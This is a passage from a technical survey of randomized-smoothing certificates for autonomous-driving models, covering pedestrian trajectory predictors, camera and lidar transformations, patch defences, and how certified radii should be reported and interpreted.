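The results date from 2020, and the detectors and denoiser are from the same period. Diffusion denoisers and fine-tuning have since raised certified accuracy in classification considerably, and the proof allows developers to use them with a detector. They would not solve the problem of matching boxes between noisy copies.

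### Certified ranges for a predicted path

A trajectory predictor is in some ways easier to certify than a detector. It takes a road user's recent positions and returns a fixed number of future ones, so there is no list of detected objects to match. Its input is also small, so the same ℓ2 radius allows a larger change to each value. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.5 is invisible when spread over a photograph, but spread evenly over eight past positions measured in metres, it moves each by 18 centimetres.

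*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad et al., 2024) applies both mean and median smoothing to pedestrian trajectory predictors, which take nine past positions and return twelve future ones. The procedure bounds each future coordinate separately, which puts a rectangle around each position in the predicted path.

Mean smoothing needs a finite output range, which positions on a street don't have. Bahari and colleagues therefore record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate that the predictor returns on its training data, and clip later predictions to that range. Like clipping pixel values, this leaves the certificate valid. However, if a pedestrian runs farther than anyone in the training data, the predicted path stops short.

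They also put a Wiener filter, a standard tool for removing noise from signals, before the predictor. Adding more noise narrows the certified range but makes predictions less accurate. At the extreme, they note, the smoothed model predicts the same path for every input, and the certified range is as narrow as possible.

The largest error that an allowed perturbation could cause is reported because it combines range and accuracy in one figure. If the predicted endpoint is 0.5 metres from the true one and the farthest point of its rectangle is 0.8 metres from the prediction, that error is at most 1.3 metres.

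Many predictors return several possible paths because a pedestrian may cross or wait. For each noisy copy of the input, the algorithm keeps only the path closest to the one the pedestrian actually took, then smooths the paths it kept. This selection requires knowing the pedestrian's true path, so a developer can do it with recorded data but a vehicle can't do it while driving. If a predictor returns only one path, the limits can be computed without the true path.

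Bahari and colleagues criticise TrajPAC, an earlier method that fits a linear model to the predictor's behaviour near the input, because it gives only a probabilistic guarantee and often needs over 30,000 samples. But their own limits are also probabilistic, because they are estimated from noisy copies of the input. Their algorithm doesn't take a failure probability as an input, so a developer who wants a stated confidence level should widen the limits as Chiang and colleagues do.

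### TrajRS and the distance from the true path

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first fixes the chosen set as all paths within a distance s of the path the pedestrian really took, usually measured as the average distance between matching positions. It then defines two kinds of robustness. Robustness for the optimal prediction means that, under every allowed perturbation, at least one of the model's predictions is in the set. Robustness for all possible predictions means that, under every allowed perturbation, every prediction is in the set.

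The procedure for both is:

1. Draw n noisy copies of the past trajectories of the pedestrian and any neighbours, and run the predictor on each.
2. Mark each copy as safe or unsafe. For the optimal prediction, a copy is safe if the best of its k predicted paths is within s of the true path. For all predictions, draw n_p paths for the copy and mark it as safe if a lower confidence bound on the share within s is at least 99%.
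3. From the number of safe copies, calculate a lower confidence bound p_L on the probability that a copy is safe.
4. Group the predicted paths and pick a representative one to return.
5. If p_L is above one half and the representative path is within s of the true path, return that path with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_L). Otherwise refuse to certify.

"All possible predictions" in practice means at least 99% of them. With 1,000 paths per copy and α = 0.001, a copy passes only if at most one path falls outside the set. Certifying one pedestrian with 1,000 noisy copies therefore requires a million predicted paths.

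The certificate guarantees that a majority of noisy copies stay safe under attack, but not that the path the system returns does. The system returns the medoid, the predicted path with the smallest total distance to the others, and the procedure checks it only on the original input. Suppose an endpoint is safe if it is within s = 2 metres of the true one, and 51% of the predicted endpoints are exactly 2 metres from it, divided equally among three evenly spaced directions. The other 49% are all at one point 3 metres from it, in one of those directions. The medoid is then the unsafe point, even though most endpoints are safe.

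When other people are nearby, the definitions allow an attacker to change each person's trajectory by up to r, but the theorem limits the combined change to R. With a pedestrian and eight neighbours, a combined radius of 0.73 metres covers a change of only 0.24 metres to each of the nine trajectories.

### The tests on pedestrian data

Zhang and colleagues tested the optimal prediction on 500 random samples from each of two datasets, with n = 10,000 and α = 0.001. ETH/UCY records pedestrians in metres, and the Stanford Drone Dataset records them from above in pixels. The predictors used 3.2 seconds of movement to forecast the next 4.8 seconds, producing 20 paths per input.

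The certified safety rate, the share of samples with a safe prediction and a radius of at least r, fell slowly as r grew and then dropped to zero at the sampling ceiling. Until then, it stayed above the original models' safety rate under attack. This is good evidence for smoothing because the certified rate is guaranteed, and a stronger attack could only lower the original models' rate.

The effect of noise on accuracy depended on the model. On ETH/UCY, raising σ from 0.1 to 1.0 metres changed the average error of Trajectron++ only from 0.28 to 0.26 metres, but raised MemoNet's from 0.23 to 0.59 metres. Some smoothed models were more accurate than the originals, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the grouping step. This comparison favours the smoothed models, because they choose their 20 paths from 200,000 candidates.

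The safety threshold on ETH/UCY was 2 metres, about seven times the typical error of the original models. If a prediction drifts steadily away from the true path, an average error of 2 metres means an error of 3.7 metres at the end. With an error that large, a pedestrian predicted to be on the pavement could be in the road. A guarantee for the best of 20 paths also doesn't identify which path that is, so the planner has to allow for all 20.

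The published radii for all possible predictions concern one pedestrian from each collection, with n = n_p = 1,000. For the pedestrian from ETH/UCY, with σ = 0.3 metres, they were:

| Model | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

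For the pedestrian from the drone collection, with σ = 3 pixels, the radius for MID rose from 4.39 at s = 40 pixels to 6.60 at 50 and 7.29 at 60, and was still 7.29 at 70.

The repeated values are the sampling ceiling. Zhang and colleagues describe a one-sided bound, which for 1,000 copies and α = 0.001 gives a ceiling of 2.463σ, or 0.74 metres and 7.39 pixels. These are slightly higher than the reported values, which instead match a two-sided bound. That bound applies only half of α to the lower limit, so the ceiling is σΦ⁻¹(0.0005^(1/1000)) ≈ 2.429σ, or 0.73 metres and 7.29 pixels. The certificates are still valid, but slightly smaller than necessary.

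So a radius of 0.73 means that no noisy copy failed. It doesn't show that Trajectron++ and MID are equally robust, or that either is as robust at 2 metres as at 5. With 100,000 copies and a one-sided bound, the same models could have reached radii of up to 1.14 metres. AgentFormer's 0.70 corresponds to 999 safe copies, one fewer than the two leading models. Zhang and colleagues say that the radii level off at a limit set by σ and n. The lower values in the table do reflect the models' behaviour, since AgentFormer and MemoNet spread their predictions more widely for this pedestrian.

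### Certifying without the true future

TrajRS cannot certify predictions while a car is driving, because every step that marks a predicted path as safe compares it with the path the pedestrian later took. A classifier's certified radius, by contrast, doesn't depend on the true label.

One way to avoid this problem is to centre the chosen set on a predicted path. The system picks a centre from one batch of noisy copies, then uses a new batch to certify that most predicted paths stay within s of it. Suppose an attack changes the input within the certified radius, and the system picks a different centre that passes the same test. More than half of the paths for the altered input are within s of the old centre, and more than half are within s of the new one. At least one path must therefore be within s of both, so the centres are at most 2s apart. This limits how far the attack can move the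 prediction but doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, also centre the certificate on the smoothed model's own prediction. They use the average of the noisy outputs and measure their variance C. A perturbation of norm r can move the average by at most

√C · √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1),

so the average stays within a tolerance t up to a radius of σ√ln(1 + t²/C). For one coordinate of a path with σ = 0.3 metres, noisy outputs that vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and a tolerance of 0.5 metres, the radius is 0.42 metres. Knowing how steeply the average changes with the input gives a better bound. If the output changes in a straight line with the input, the radius in the example rises to 0.75 metres, which is exact.

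Zhang and Frank tested the method on predicting the rotation of handwritten digits and the age of faces, not on driving. Their confidence intervals for the variance and slope are only approximate for a finite sample. In a test on 100 images of digits, an attack broke two certificates, one of them with a perturbation only 39% as large as the certified radius. They attribute these failures to estimation error. A safety argument would need intervals that are valid at the sample size used.

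### Keeping several possible futures apart

A single smoothed path poorly describes a pedestrian who might either cross or wait. Suppose the model predicts that the pedestrian will stay put for 60% of the noisy copies of the input, and that they will walk 4 metres into the road for the other 40%. The average prediction is 1.6 metres into the road, which the model did not predict for any copy. The median prediction is that the pedestrian stays put, but its certified range includes the full 4 metres once the radius exceeds about 0.25σ.

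Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, smooth each group of similar predicted paths separately. The procedure predicts paths from a first batch of noisy copies of the input and sorts them into groups with a clustering algorithm. It then puts a box around most of the paths in each group, giving a range for every coordinate at every time step, and assigns any other path to its nearest box. Finally, it uses new noisy copies to bound the probability of each group and each box.

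The smoothed model takes the outputs in each group, discards a share of the highest and lowest values of each coordinate, and averages the rest. It then picks one group's average at random as its prediction, with larger groups more likely to be picked. The certificate gives a minimum probability that this prediction falls inside one of the boxes under any perturbation of norm r. A separate confidence level accounts for sampling error.

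Suppose there is only one group, its box holds 85% of the noisy outputs, and the smoothed model takes 30 outputs, discards 20% at each end and averages the rest. The average must lie in the box if at most six outputs fall outside it, which happens with probability 85%. A perturbation of 0.25σ can reduce the share of outputs in the box to 78%, which lowers the guaranteed probability to 52%. Discarding 40% at each end raises it to 99%, but the average then uses only the middle fifth of the values and is close to a median. Figueiredo and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative and note that extra groups can weaken them further.

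The method doesn't need the true future, but it must use the same division into groups for every input in the ball. If a vehicle forms new groups from each input, an attack can change the groups as well as the paths, and the theorem no longer applies to the result. Choosing σ separately for each image causes the same problem.

Figueiredo and colleagues also tested the method on L-GAP, a collection of left turns in a driving simulator. The automated vehicle went ahead if the model gave a probability above 95% that the other driver would wait. Both went ahead in 2.5% of 200 situations with grouped smoothing, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with trimmed averaging but no groups. The two older methods merged the possible futures and often produced overconfident predictions. These rates were measured on recorded situations and are not certified limits. The measure also favors caution, since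 a vehicle that never went ahead would score 0%.

The paper reports a 27% improvement in how closely the smoothed predictions match a reference distribution. That distribution consists of the base model's own predictions on noisy copies of the input, although the abstract calls it the ground truth. The improvement over plain averaging was 19%.

### Measured resistance to realistic attacks

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, measured how smoothing holds up against known attacks and left certificates to future work. The trajectory studies therefore provide different kinds of evidence:

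| Work | Certified property | Needs the true path? |
|---|---|---|
| Bahari and colleagues | Range around each predicted position | Only with several predictions per input |
| TrajRS | Most noisy copies give predictions near the true path | Yes |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Minimum probability of a prediction inside the boxes | No |
| Schumann and colleagues | None | Only to measure errors |

The attacks slightly change a driver's acceleration and steering, so that a real car could follow the altered path. Schumann and colleagues limited the change in position to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre and smoothed with 20 noisy copies. They added noise either to the past positions or to the controls, from which they recalculated the positions. The table gives some of the average errors in metres on L-GAP and on rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts.

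| Model and data | Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Positions, σ = 0.25 m | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Controls, σ = 1 m | 0.79 | 10.60 | 10.09 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Controls, σ = 0.25 m, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
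| ADAPT, rounD | Positions, σ = 0.25 m | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Controls, σ = 0.25 m | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Positions, σ = 0.25 m | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |

Smoothing can reduce the damage from an attack by a factor of ten, leave it almost unchanged, or double it. Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing consistently improves robustness, because for each model they found one setting that helped against every attack they ran. They found those settings using the same data on which they report results, so a developer with a different model would have to search for a suitable setting again.

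Twenty noisy copies would also be too few for a useful certificate. Even if all of them agreed, the largest certified radius at α = 0.001 would be 0.55σ. With σ = 0.25 metres, that is a combined change of 14 centimetres over the whole observed path, much smaller than the attacks in the table.

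## Certifying against camera motion, rotation and other physical changes

A tiny turn of a camera changes the image far more, in the ℓ2 norm, than an ordinary smoothing certificate allows. In an image 1,024 pixels wide that spans 60°, a turn of 0.06° shifts the scene by about one pixel. This changes pixel values along edges but not within uniform areas. If a white lamppost 500 pixels tall stands against a black background, the shift flips about 500 pixels between black and white on each side of it. With three colour values per pixel, the change at the lamppost alone has a norm of √3,000 ≈ 55. The largest radius in the 2019 ImageNet results was 3.

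A change in lighting has the same effect. Raising every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by a tenth of the brightness range produces a change with a norm of about 39, although the picture is still easy to recognise.

These changes are large when measured pixel by pixel, but a single number, such as an angle, a distance or a brightness shift, describes each of them. A certificate can cover a range of values for that number instead of a ball of images.

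### Noise on the parameter

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) smooths a classifier against brightness changes by adding the same random number to every pixel, instead of separate noise to each one. The smoothed model returns the label that the classifier predicts most often over many randomly brightened and darkened copies of the image.

The earlier proof then applies almost unchanged. Brightening an image by b and then adding random brightness is the same as adding random brightness centred on b instead of 0. The attack therefore still only moves the centre of a Gaussian, but along a line of brightness values. If 9,500 of 10,000 copies agree and the brightness noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the radius is 0.3 × 1.58 = 0.47, so no brightness shift of less than 47% of the range can change the label.

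The proof carries over this directly only if applying the change twice equals applying it once with the two parameters added. Gaussian blur meets this condition if the parameter is the squared blur radius. According to Li and colleagues, whole-pixel shifts also meet it if the system fills the gap at the image's edge by reflection. Filling the gap with black breaks the condition, but a developer can then check every possible shift one by one. Neither kind of filling reproduces the new scenery that a real camera would capture at that edge. Brightness changes stop adding up when the sensor saturates, because darkening an overexposed image does not recover the lost detail.

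Certifying against contrast changes takes an extra step because contrast multiplies the pixel values. A contrast change therefore also rescales the brightness noise that follows it, so the two Gaussians no longer have the same width. Li and colleagues first bound how far this change in width can lower the label's probability, then apply the usual formula to that reduced probability.

Exponential noise suits blur better than Gaussian noise because blur can only be positive. With two possible answers and noise of standard deviation s, its certified radius is −s·ln(2(1 − p_A)). At p_A = 0.99 this is 3.9s, compared with 2.3s for Gaussian noise, provided the base model is equally confident under both.

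### Why rotation needs an error bound

Rotating a digital image by 15° twice does not give quite the same result as rotating it by 30° once. The rotated pixels fall between the points of the original grid, so the software interpolates each new value as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. The second rotation then averages values that are already averages. Random rotations of an image that an attacker has already rotated therefore differ from random rotations of the original, and the proof no longer applies. Scaling has the same problem.

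Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, add noise to the rotation angle and bound the interpolation error separately. Depending on how they obtain that bound, the guarantee is heuristic, holds over a distribution of images, or holds for an individual image.

Li and colleagues instead put Gaussian noise on the pixels and cover the angles with a grid:

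1. Choose closely spaced angles across the range and rotate the image to each of them.
2. Calculate an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance from the image at any angle in the range to the nearest rotated image on the grid.
3. Run ordinary smoothing on every rotated image to get its label and certified radius.
4. Certify the whole range if all the labels agree and every radius is larger than M.

Step 2 is difficult because there are infinitely many angles between two grid points. Li and colleagues measure the distance at a second, finer set of angles and add an allowance for how much it could change between them. They calculate the allowance from the image's colour differences and each pixel's distance from the centre. For CIFAR-10 they used 556 grid angles, with 200 finer ones in each gap. Only the 556 grid images have to go through the network with noise added, because the finer angles only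 require comparing pixels.

Unlike segmentation, this procedure needs no multiple-testing correction for the grid, because it certifies the range only if every angle passes. If the claim is false, at least one angle has too small a true radius, and the chance that this angle passes is at most α. This argument requires the developer to fix the label and M before counting votes.

The table shows results for 500 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns give accuracy under the stronger of the attacks Li and colleagues tried.

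| Change | Range | Certified accuracy | Smoothed model, attacked | Ordinary model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | Squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift | Up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

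For brightness and blur, the certificates are nearly tight, and smoothing greatly improves resistance to attack. For rotation and scaling, smoothing provides a proof but little or no extra robustness. The ordinary model resisted scaling attacks better than the smoothed one, probably because pixel noise makes every image harder to classify. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to harder changes, including pixelation and non-Gaussian blurs, but with lower certified accuracy than for the simpler ones.

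The rotation certificate also has two limits that matter for driving. First, Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so that no corners appear or disappear. This removes about a fifth of a square photograph, but about 60% of a street scene twice as wide as it is high. Second, the certificate is computed from the unrotated image. A vehicle that receives a rotated image cannot recover the original exactly, so it cannot simply run the same procedure on the road. Fischer and colleagues address this for individual certificates by computing which originals could have produced the image.

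### What a moving camera adds

A rotation of the image corresponds to a camera rolling about its viewing direction. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a movement of 10 centimetres shifts an object 5 metres away by 20 pixels and an object 50 metres away by 2 pixels. Surfaces that were hidden also come into view. A single photograph doesn't contain enough information to calculate the new image.

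The calculation requires a 3D model of the scene, usually a dense point cloud, which is a list of coloured points with their positions. Software projects each point onto the image and keeps the one nearest the camera when several land on the same pixel.

If the complete point cloud is available, smoothing can add noise to the camera's position. Camera motion smoothing projects the scene from thousands of random positions and takes a vote over the model's predictions on the resulting images. Movements along one axis add up exactly because the software always projects from the original points, so the certificate needs no error bound. But each sample needs a new projection, and a real camera would have to shake to collect the images.

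### Pixel-wise smoothing

In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) reduce the number of projections by adding noise to the pixels. They project the scene from evenly spaced camera positions along one axis, then add Gaussian noise to each projected image and count the votes. The noisy copies need no further projections.

As with rotation, the certificate must also cover the positions between the grid points. As the camera moves, each pixel shows one scene point over an interval of positions and then switches to another. If the grid step is shorter than the shortest such interval, a pixel can switch at most once between neighbouring grid points. In any view between two neighbouring grid points, each pixel therefore has the value it has in one of the two images taken at those points.

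If the ℓ2 distance between the two neighbouring images is D, the squared distances from the patchwork to the left and right images add up to D², so the smaller is at most D²/2. Every view in between is therefore within D/√2 of a projected image, and the certificate holds if every projected image has the same label and a radius larger than D/√2. With D = 1 and σ = 0.5, this requires a label probability of at least 92%.

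Hu and colleagues tested the method on MetaRoom, a collection of 20 kinds of indoor objects with complete point clouds. One version calculates the step from the complete point cloud. Another estimates it from how fast points can move across the image. A third needs only the points visible in one frame, which a depth camera can supply, but assumes that hidden points never appear in front of the known ones. The table gives the number of projected frames and the certified accuracy for movement along the viewing direction. The pixel-wise versions include a diffusion denoiser.

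| Method | Frames for ±10 mm | Accuracy at ±10 mm | Accuracy at ±20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion smoothing | 10,000 | 49.1% | 47.5% |
| Pixel-wise, complete cloud | 3,500 | 39.2% | 30.0% |
| Pixel-wise, estimated step | 5,100 | 39.2% | 29.2% |
| Pixel-wise, one frame | 5,900 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

The "approximately 80% certified accuracy" in the abstract is a share of the older method's result, since 39.2% is 80% of 49.1%. At 20 millimetres the share falls to 63%. The denoiser also greatly affects the results. Without it, certified accuracy with the complete cloud was 22.3% at 10 millimetres and 14.2% for a sideways turn of up to 0.25°.

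The reduction applies only to projections. Each of the 3,500 frames needs its own vote, so with 10,000 noisy copies per frame, one certificate would take 35 million runs of the network, compared with 10,000 for camera motion smoothing. Hu and colleagues count frames because they consider image capture the most resource-intensive part. For a developer who already has a fast renderer and a large network, the older method may take less computation.

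A range of 10 millimetres could cover vibration or a slightly displaced mount, but not the vehicle's own motion, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 46 centimetres between frames at 30 frames per second. Hu and colleagues certify one axis at a time, while a loose camera can shift and rotate on several at once. They acknowledge that they have not tested the method on real driving data and that their projection method may differ from real imaging.

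*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* avoids sampling error. It also covers the camera's range of motion with dense projections, but uses linear programming to bound the pixel values. It then applies neural network verification, which it extends from norm-bounded changes to handle camera motion, so it has the scaling problems of other deterministic methods.

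### COMMIT: camera and lidar together

Many automated vehicles combine camera images with point clouds from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. In *COMMIT* (2025), Huang, Chu and colleagues certify detectors that use both. In their tests, the camera stays still while the car ahead either turns by up to 30° in each direction or stands 10 to 15 metres away. Both sensors record the same change, so an attacker cannot choose the image and the point cloud independently.

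The method again uses a grid, with steps of 0.1° or 1 centimetre. The noise has a standard deviation of σ_x on the pixels and σ_p on the lidar coordinates. If M_x and M_p are the largest distances from any intermediate position to the grid for the two sensors, the combined shift in standard deviations is

√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²).

Huang and colleagues then use median smoothing to convert this shift into percentiles of the noisy outputs. With M_x = 0.15, M_p = 0.20 and σ = 0.25 for both sensors, the shift is 1 and the lower limit is the 15.9th percentile.

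For detection, the procedure calculates the lower percentile of the confidence score at every grid position, and the certificate holds if the smallest value is at least 0.8. For location, it bounds the seven numbers that describe a three-dimensional box (its centre, dimensions and heading). It then divides the smallest possible overlap with the true box by the largest possible combined volume. The result is a lower bound on the intersection over union, and this bound must exceed 0.5. It can be loose because the smallest overlap and the largest combined volume may come from different boxes.

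Huang and colleagues also assume, without proof, that within one grid step no two images differ by more than the images at the ends of the step. The 2024 preprint of *COMMIT* calls this hard to prove and supports it with plots of randomly chosen image pairs. For rotation, those pairs came from intervals of 0.06°, shorter than the 0.1° steps in the certificates. The plots show camera images but not lidar points. The published certificates therefore depend on this assumption as well as on the 95% sampling confidence.

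### The simulator results

Huang and colleagues ran their tests in CARLA, an open driving simulator, with 62 scenes for each change. They varied the colour of the car ahead and whether buildings and pedestrians were present. For rotation, each scene needed 600 grid intervals, with 1,000 noisy copies per interval. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a certified detection and a certified overlap.

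| Model | Sensors | ±20°: detection | ±20°: overlap | ±30°: detection | ±30°: overlap | 10–15 m: detection | 10–15 m: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50 | 69 | 50 | 53 | 61 | 48 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100 | 0 | 99.7 (see below) | 0 | 85 | 0 |

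According to the abstract, combined sensors have an advantage of at most 48.39% over single ones. This matches the certified overlap of CLOCs at 10 to 15 metres, where both single-sensor models have 0%. But the gap is larger for rotations of up to 25°, where CLOCs has a certified overlap of 67.74% and the single-sensor models again have 0%.

Combining sensors does not always improve results. At ±20°, the lidar model has a certified overlap in every scene, compared with only 69% of scenes for CLOCs, and the camera model beats CLOCs on detection. FocalsConv and MVX-Net have excellent detection results under rotation but no certified overlap. The results support only the claim that some combined models have stronger certificates for some changes, and that the way a model combines its sensors matters a great deal.

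Some of the 0% results reflect the method more than the models. The smoothed MVX-Net kept sufficient overlap in every scene under every attack that Huang and colleagues tried, yet its certified overlap is always 0%. The lidar model's zeros for detection instead arose because its confidence scores under noise could fall below 0.8, even though its boxes were usually accurate.

The 99.7% for MVX-Net must be an error. A certified rate cannot exceed the rate under attack, which was 93.55%, and no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives 99.7%.

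A simulator makes these tests possible because it can show the same scene with the car at hundreds of exact angles. But the tests don't establish whether the results hold for real sensors, which are subject to dirt, glare, rain, stray lidar reflections and small errors in alignment or timing. All the scenes came from one simulated town, which also supplied the training data, and the images measured only 64 by 87 pixels. The certificates don't cover a car that turns and changes its distance at the same time, as it does when changing lanes.

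### Why stickers and patches need another method

Neither approach works for a printed patch. Its ℓ2 norm is too large, like that of the sticker on the stop sign, and a single parameter like an angle can't describe it, because the attacker can choose every printed dot.

A patch can alter only the area it covers. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) shows the network one narrow column of the image at a time, classifies every possible column, and takes a vote. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + b − 1 columns of width b. Each column it touches can switch from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes.

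For an image 224 pixels wide, with columns 19 pixels wide and a patch of 32 pixels, the patch can touch at most 50 of the 224 columns. A lead of more than 100 votes is therefore safe. If 170 columns give "stop sign" and 54 give "yield sign", no patch of that size can change the answer, whatever its pattern or position. The result has no sampling error because the system counts every column. Using square blocks instead would mean counting 50,176 of them for a 224-by-224 image.

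The certified size is in pixels, so the physical size it covers depends on distance. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide when the car is 20 metres away is 64 pixels wide at 10 metres.

| Physical change | Suitable certificate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to any pixels | Ordinary smoothing | ℓ2 norm |
| Brightness, contrast | Noise on the brightness and contrast parameters | Percentage change |
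| Gaussian blur | Exponential noise on the blur parameter | Squared blur radius, in pixels² |
| Shifted image | Noise on the shift, or a check of every shift | Pixels |
| Camera roll, zoom | Pixel noise on a grid of rotated or scaled images, with an interpolation bound | Degrees, percentage scale |
| Camera moved or turned in a known scene | Camera motion smoothing or pixel-wise smoothing | Millimetres, degrees |
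| Car ahead turned or moved, seen by camera and lidar | COMMIT, if its grid assumption holds | Degrees, metres |
| Sticker or printed patch | Vote over columns or blocks of the image | Patch width in pixels |

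## Reporting a certificate and judging a reported one

A certified radius means little unless the conditions under which it holds are stated. A radius of 0.34 could be in pixel values or metres, and the developer might have certified it for every test image or only the easiest fifth. A good report lets a reader recalculate the radius and see which inputs and outputs it covers.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the part of the international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* on formal methods, requires a stability criterion to define at least the inputs it covers, the possible outputs and the property that should hold. A smoothing certificate needs more detail because it also depends on noise and sampling.

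### What a report must state

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The certified model, and whether the vehicle runs it | Only the smoothed model has the certificate. A vehicle that runs the base model, or a network retrained since the test, has none. |
| The chosen set | In the earlier street scene, the same votes gave a radius of 0.06 for "car" and 0.42 for "vehicle". |
| The norm and the input scale | A radius of 0.5 lets one value change by half the brightness range if values run from 0 to 1, but by only half a grey level if they run from 0 to 255. |
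| Where the noise enters | Resizing and normalising change the size of a perturbation. |
| The noise level σ | Together with α and the number of copies, it sets the largest radius the procedure can return. |
| The number of noisy copies | The copies that choose the answer must be separate from those that count the votes. |
| The failure probability α, and what it covers | It may apply to one label, to all pixels of an image or to a whole drive. |
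| The method and formula behind the radius | A sampled radius has a guarantee that a predicted one may lack. |
| Abstentions | Leaving them out makes the model look better. |
| The test cases and their selection | The results apply only to scenes like the ones tested. |
| Certified accuracy at several radii, including 0 | A single radius or an average hides how the model does elsewhere. |

The most important thing to report is whether the vehicle runs the smoothed model. Certifying a street scene can take a minute or more, so a developer may certify the smoothed model offline and equip the car with the base model, which the certificate does not cover. If the vehicle runs the smoothed model, the report should also give the number of noisy copies it uses on the road, because a system that uses few copies abstains sooner under attack.

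The report should state which radius formula it uses, because the two-way form can give a smaller radius than the form with a separate runner-up. Delattre and colleagues note that the difference matters more at high noise levels, where the votes spread over more labels.

Some published radii come from a model's predictions instead of sampling. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one for 19% to 23% of test examples, by 27% to 37% on average. A larger prediction may still be correct, because the sampled radius is a lower bound, but the sampling doesn't support it. A report should call predicted radii estimates.

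Changing what is counted can easily inflate a percentage. Suppose a smoothed model labels 700 of 1,000 test images correctly, labels 200 wrongly and abstains on 100. The certified radius is at least 0.5 for 490 of the correct labels and 90 of the wrong ones.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct and certified, out of all images | 49% |
| Correct and certified, out of images without an abstention | 54% |
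| Certified, whether correct or not, out of all images | 58% |
| Correct and certified, out of correctly labelled images | 70% |

Only the 49% is certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

The number of test images can also be misleading. If 500 images come from only five drives and the frames within each drive are nearly identical, they provide little more evidence than five images. A certified accuracy of 70% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points when measured on 500 independent images, and by about 40 when measured on five.

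ISO/IEC permits comparing networks only if they perform the same task and the criterion is used to prove the same objective over the same inputs. The 86% and 41% reported for the same network on Cityscapes show that smoothing results are comparable only if the image sizes and noise settings also match.

### Converting a radius into grey levels

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius R allows a change of 255·R grey levels in one value, or 255·R/√d in each of d values. A 1,024 × 512 colour image has 1,572,864 values. For such an image, a radius of 0.34 allows these changes:

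| Where the change goes | Values changed | Grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 1,572,864 | 0.07 |
| A pedestrian of 20 × 50 pixels | 3,000 | 1.6 |
| A sign of 10 × 10 pixels | 300 | 5 |
| One pixel, all three colours | 3 | 50 |
| One colour of one pixel | 1 | 87 |

The change in each row uses up the whole radius, so an attacker can't make two of them at once. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so it can't record a change of 0.07. In such a file, the radius allows about 7,500 values, or half a percent of the image, to change by one level each.

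These figures are wrong if the developer used another scale. On values from −1 to 1, a radius of 0.34 covers half as much change, or 43 levels in one value. If the developer divided the values by 0.25 before adding noise, it covers 22 levels. On values from 0 to 255, it covers less than one level.

If a report omits the scale, a reader may still be able to infer it from σ, which has the same units as the radius. Noise with σ = 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255 would be invisible and hardly affect accuracy. If the smoothed model is clearly less accurate than the base model at σ = 0.5, the scale is probably much shorter.

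### What an average radius hides

Many papers summarise a model with its average certified radius, counting a radius of zero for every image the model gets wrong. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop using this metric.

They compare two classifiers on a test set with equal numbers of two labels. The constant classifier ignores the image and always returns the first label. The other is correct on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, their average radii are:

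| Noisy copies | Constant classifier | Classifier correct on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice with the number of copies, although the classifiers stay the same. Above 200 copies the constant classifier always has the higher average, and at 100,000 it leads by about 1.90 to 1.27. If the two labels were "no pedestrian" and "pedestrian", the constant classifier would miss every pedestrian despite its higher average.

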